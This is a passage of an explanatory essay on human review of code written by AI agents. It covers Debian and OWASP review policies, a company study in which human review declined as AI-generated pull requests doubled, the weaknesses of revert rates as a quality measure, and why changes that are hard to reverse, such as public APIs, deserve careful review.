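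Debian's resolution asks contributors to check their own submissions but doesn't require a second reader, and Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that existing review practice stays as it was. Newman and colleagues describe both Debian and OWASP as requiring human review of all pull requests, which is too strong for Debian. OWASP's wording also doesn't rule out approval by the developer who directed the agent, although it recommends specific reviewers for sensitive files.

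An owner who has read the agent's change can explain and repair it. But the owner also set the task, so they may check that a new discount works, for example, without asking whether anyone needs the public function added with it. A second reader is more likely to question whether the function is needed.

Holding someone accountable for a change gives them a reason to review it. A developer quoted by Houck refuses to leave final review to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's rules invert how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. But some reviewers rubber-stamp changes, so a name on an approval doesn't prove that the person read the change.

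### A company where human review shrank

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed evidence from a single company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

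| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Had any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Had a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Had an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled in the tenth month. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they adopted the tools with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times the old level with heavier use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the data can't show how much of it AI caused. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

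AI review replaced some human review, but not most of it. About two-thirds of pull requests still had a human reviewer, but the company's pull requests had tripled while its number of reviewers had grown by only half. Approvals without comments stayed at about half of all pull requests, while reviews with comments became rarer. By the end, 79% of pull requests had no written comment from a human reviewer, up from 61%.

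The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. People who made AI-labelled changes opened more bug fixes in the following two weeks than people who made other changes, but they also opened about as many extra features, so the additional fixes seem to reflect more work overall rather than more mistakes. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but say they "cannot rule out quality costs".

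### What a flat revert rate can hide

These results are evidence against the fear that less human review quickly leads to disaster, but they don't show that the missing reviews were worthless. The whole company shifted to AI review at about the same time, so there was no comparable group that kept the old process. It's therefore unknown whether reverts would have fallen further with more human review.

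The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays steady. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reverts, and monthly volume rises from 1,000 to 3,100, the same proportional increase as at this company. Reverts would rise from 20 to 62 a month. If each revert follows a fault that customers noticed, customers would notice about three times as many faults.

The measure also counts pull requests that are themselves reverts, not those that someone later reverted. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, so they less often undid other work, but this doesn't show that developers kept more of the AI-written changes.

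The short follow-up is also a problem. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so many of the changes had been in use for less than six months.

Even with years of data, reverts would miss many design mistakes, because people revert a change only when they notice a problem and find undoing the change easier than repairing it. After `parcel` releases `get_discount`, the team has to deprecate the function before deleting it in a pull request titled something like "Remove old discount function". The team removes the misplaced database query during a refactoring, if at all, and neither removal is counted as a revert.

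Counting later edits, by contrast, can miss a badly designed public function, which may get very few edits because the team can't change it without breaking users' code. Kraishan found that none of five coding agents caused measurably more follow-up work per changed line than human contributors did. That finding is reassuring for ordinary code, but less so for public APIs.

Other measures can lead to different conclusions than reverts do. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports Faros AI's finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI adoption. That figure has the same weaknesses as Faros's figure for review time. To measure structural harm, a team would do better to count how many parts of the system a typical request affects and how often the team has to deprecate something it added within the past two years.

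### What changes when a mistake can't be undone

Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. For architecture and public APIs, the first two depend largely on how hard the change is to reverse.

| Change | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|
| A private function with a few callers | One revert, in minutes |
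| A database query in the wrong part, used once | A correction by one or two teams |
| The same query after other developers copy it | Corrections by several teams, and a wait for their releases |
| A public function that the team hasn't released | One revert, in minutes |
| The same function after release | A notice, a new major version, and work by every user who calls it |
| A conversion of stored data | A tested way back, which may not exist |

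A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Take the earlier assumptions that 5% of changes contain a design fault, a careful reviewer catches 70% of them, and a design review takes 45 minutes. The reviewing time per fault caught is:

0.75 hours / (0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 21 hours

In working time alone, review is worthwhile if catching a fault saves more than 21 hours. Catching a fault in a private function saves far less if the change takes ten minutes to revert. But if 300 shops each spend 15 minutes finding out whether `parcel` 3.0.0 affects them, that alone takes 75 hours.

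The time saved by catching the courier company's database query early depends on how much it would be copied. If nobody copies it, replacing it properly takes a day and a half whether somebody notices now or next month, so catching it early saves almost nothing. If ten copies spread before somebody notices, the work grows to nine days, so catching the first one saves up to 60 hours.

These inputs are invented, and a real team's could be several times larger or smaller. Good routing also lowers the threshold, because the changes selected for review should contain more faults.

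Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort therefore holds for changes that the team can withdraw by itself. OpenAI's product probably met that condition, since its users were mostly OpenAI staff, with some outside testers. The argument fails for a published library, because the team can stop distributing a function but can't remove it from programs that already use it. Scenario tests don't solve this problem, because they can all pass whether or not `get_discount` is public.

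The complaint that review is too slow is also much weaker if only hard-to-reverse changes need careful review. In the earlier example, 15 of the 100 changes were hard to reverse.

The complaint about rubber-stamping still applies. A careless reviewer can approve a permanent mistake, so reserving human review for these changes helps only if reviewers have time for them and the team checks what they catch.

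However, accountability doesn't require a person to read every change that a team can easily withdraw, because whoever runs the service can be responsible if the change fails. A public API is different because somebody has to decide what the project will promise before outsiders depend on it. The argument from unwritten constraints is also stronger for public APIs than for internal changes. If an internal change breaks such a constraint, the team can undo the change and write the rule down. After a release, outsiders may already depend on the change by the time the team learns about the rule.

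Houck's argument about shared understanding applies even when changes are easy to reverse. A team can revert any one of a thousand changes in minutes and still have nobody who understands their combined effect. This is a reason for people to read code and discuss designs regularly, which Laycock also wants, but it doesn't require them to approve every change. Reading a random sample would help.

A library's maintainers commit to a public API change when they release it, not when they merge it. A team that is short of reviewers could therefore let agents merge additions to the public API and have a person review them all before each release. If `parcel` has 40 merged changes between releases, the API owner might have to consider only five new names. Deleting one of them before the release still takes a single pull request, though any internal code that uses it must change too.

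This arrangement doesn't catch changes in behaviour, such as `quote` returning cents, because they add nothing to the list of names. It also doesn't suit a web service that deploys every merge immediately, or a change that converts stored data as soon as it runs. In those cases, the person has to review the change before the merge.
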